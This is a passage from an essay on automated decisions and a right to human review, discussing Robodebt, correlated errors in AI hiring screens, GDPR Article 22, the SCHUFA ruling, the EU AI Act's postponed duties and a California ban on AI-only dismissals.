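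Other parts of the story support his critics. Having officials investigate each case was slow, which limited how many people the department could accuse at once. Huq acknowledges that a human decision can act as a brake in this way, but he does not think this justifies an individual right.

Appeals had a mixed record. From 2017, the tribunal member Terry Carney ruled in several cases that averaging did not prove a debt. The department did not challenge those rulings in court, and it kept using averaging in other people's cases, so correcting individual cases did not correct the system. But individuals who went to court eventually stopped the scheme. A right to challenge a decision about oneself can therefore force an unwilling government to repair its system.

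Some people really had under-reported steady earnings, and averaging may have given roughly the right figure for them. They lost no money they were entitled to keep. Yet the department made them disprove a claim for which it had no proper evidence, and it would have sent the same demand to an honest person with the same annual income. Their complaint is similar to that of the man whose office refused him based on probabilities, but more serious, because the government was accusing them of something.

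### One system deciding everywhere

A rejected job applicant can usually try somewhere else, but this protects people from mistakes only if employers make different ones. Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 20% of qualified applicants. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject the same qualified person is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. If all ten use the same screening system with the same settings, the chance is 20%. Each employer's accuracy is the same in both cases, so an employer that tests only its own decisions will not notice the difference.

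Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022) that one employer's arbitrary decision need not wrong an applicant, but arbitrary exclusion from a broad range of opportunities does. In a lawsuit filed in 2023, Derek Mobley alleged that he had applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used screening tools from the software company Workday, and got none of them. He claims the tools discriminate, which Workday denies.

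People's errors are not independent either, and a widely shared prejudice can exclude someone from every job in town. But Katz and Zamir found that language models' decisions vary far less than people's. They note that this consistency, though usually a virtue, has drawbacks. One is the loss of second chances. Having a person approve each rejection would not restore them if every reviewer accepted the same score. Employers or lenders could instead use different systems, and applicants could have a right to correct a false record at its source. In the benefits case there is only one welfare office, so the second chance is the appeal, which would also be lost if the tribunal used the office's system to prepare its cases.

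### The law as it stands

European law comes closest to a right to a human decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It exempts decisions that are necessary for a contract, made with the person's explicit consent, or authorised by other legislation with suitable safeguards. In cases of contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

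The word "solely" seems to let an organisation avoid the rule by having somebody sign each decision. The EU's Court of Justice partly ruled this out in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. SCHUFA had scored how likely a woman was to repay a loan, and a bank had turned her down. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a score and that the bank had made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, Article 22 would probably still apply to the benefits case if the official who signed almost always followed the recommendation.

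In a 2025 case, the court added that people can ask for an explanation they can understand of the procedures and principles actually applied to their data. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after Dun & Bradstreet Austria assessed the customer's credit.

The EU's AI Act instead regulates the systems. For high-risk uses, which include many decisions about benefits, credit and jobs, the people who oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, and override or stop it. These duties were due to apply from August 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), legislators have postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

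Robodebt would probably not have counted as AI under the Act, which is not meant to cover software that only carries out rules written by people. Article 22 has no such limit, because dividing income by 26 is also automated processing. A legislature that wants to prevent another Robodebt should therefore regulate automated decisions, not only those that involve AI.

In September 2026, California banned employers from firing workers on the decision of an AI system alone. The value of such a ban depends on what counts as a human decision. If a manager only has to click "confirm", a dismissed worker's letter will have a name on it, but nobody will be able to tell her why she lost her job. Courts could ask, as in the SCHUFA case, how strongly the manager relied on the output. They could see that a manager who confirmed 200 dismissals in ten minutes had not decided any of them, even without knowing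 how the system worked.
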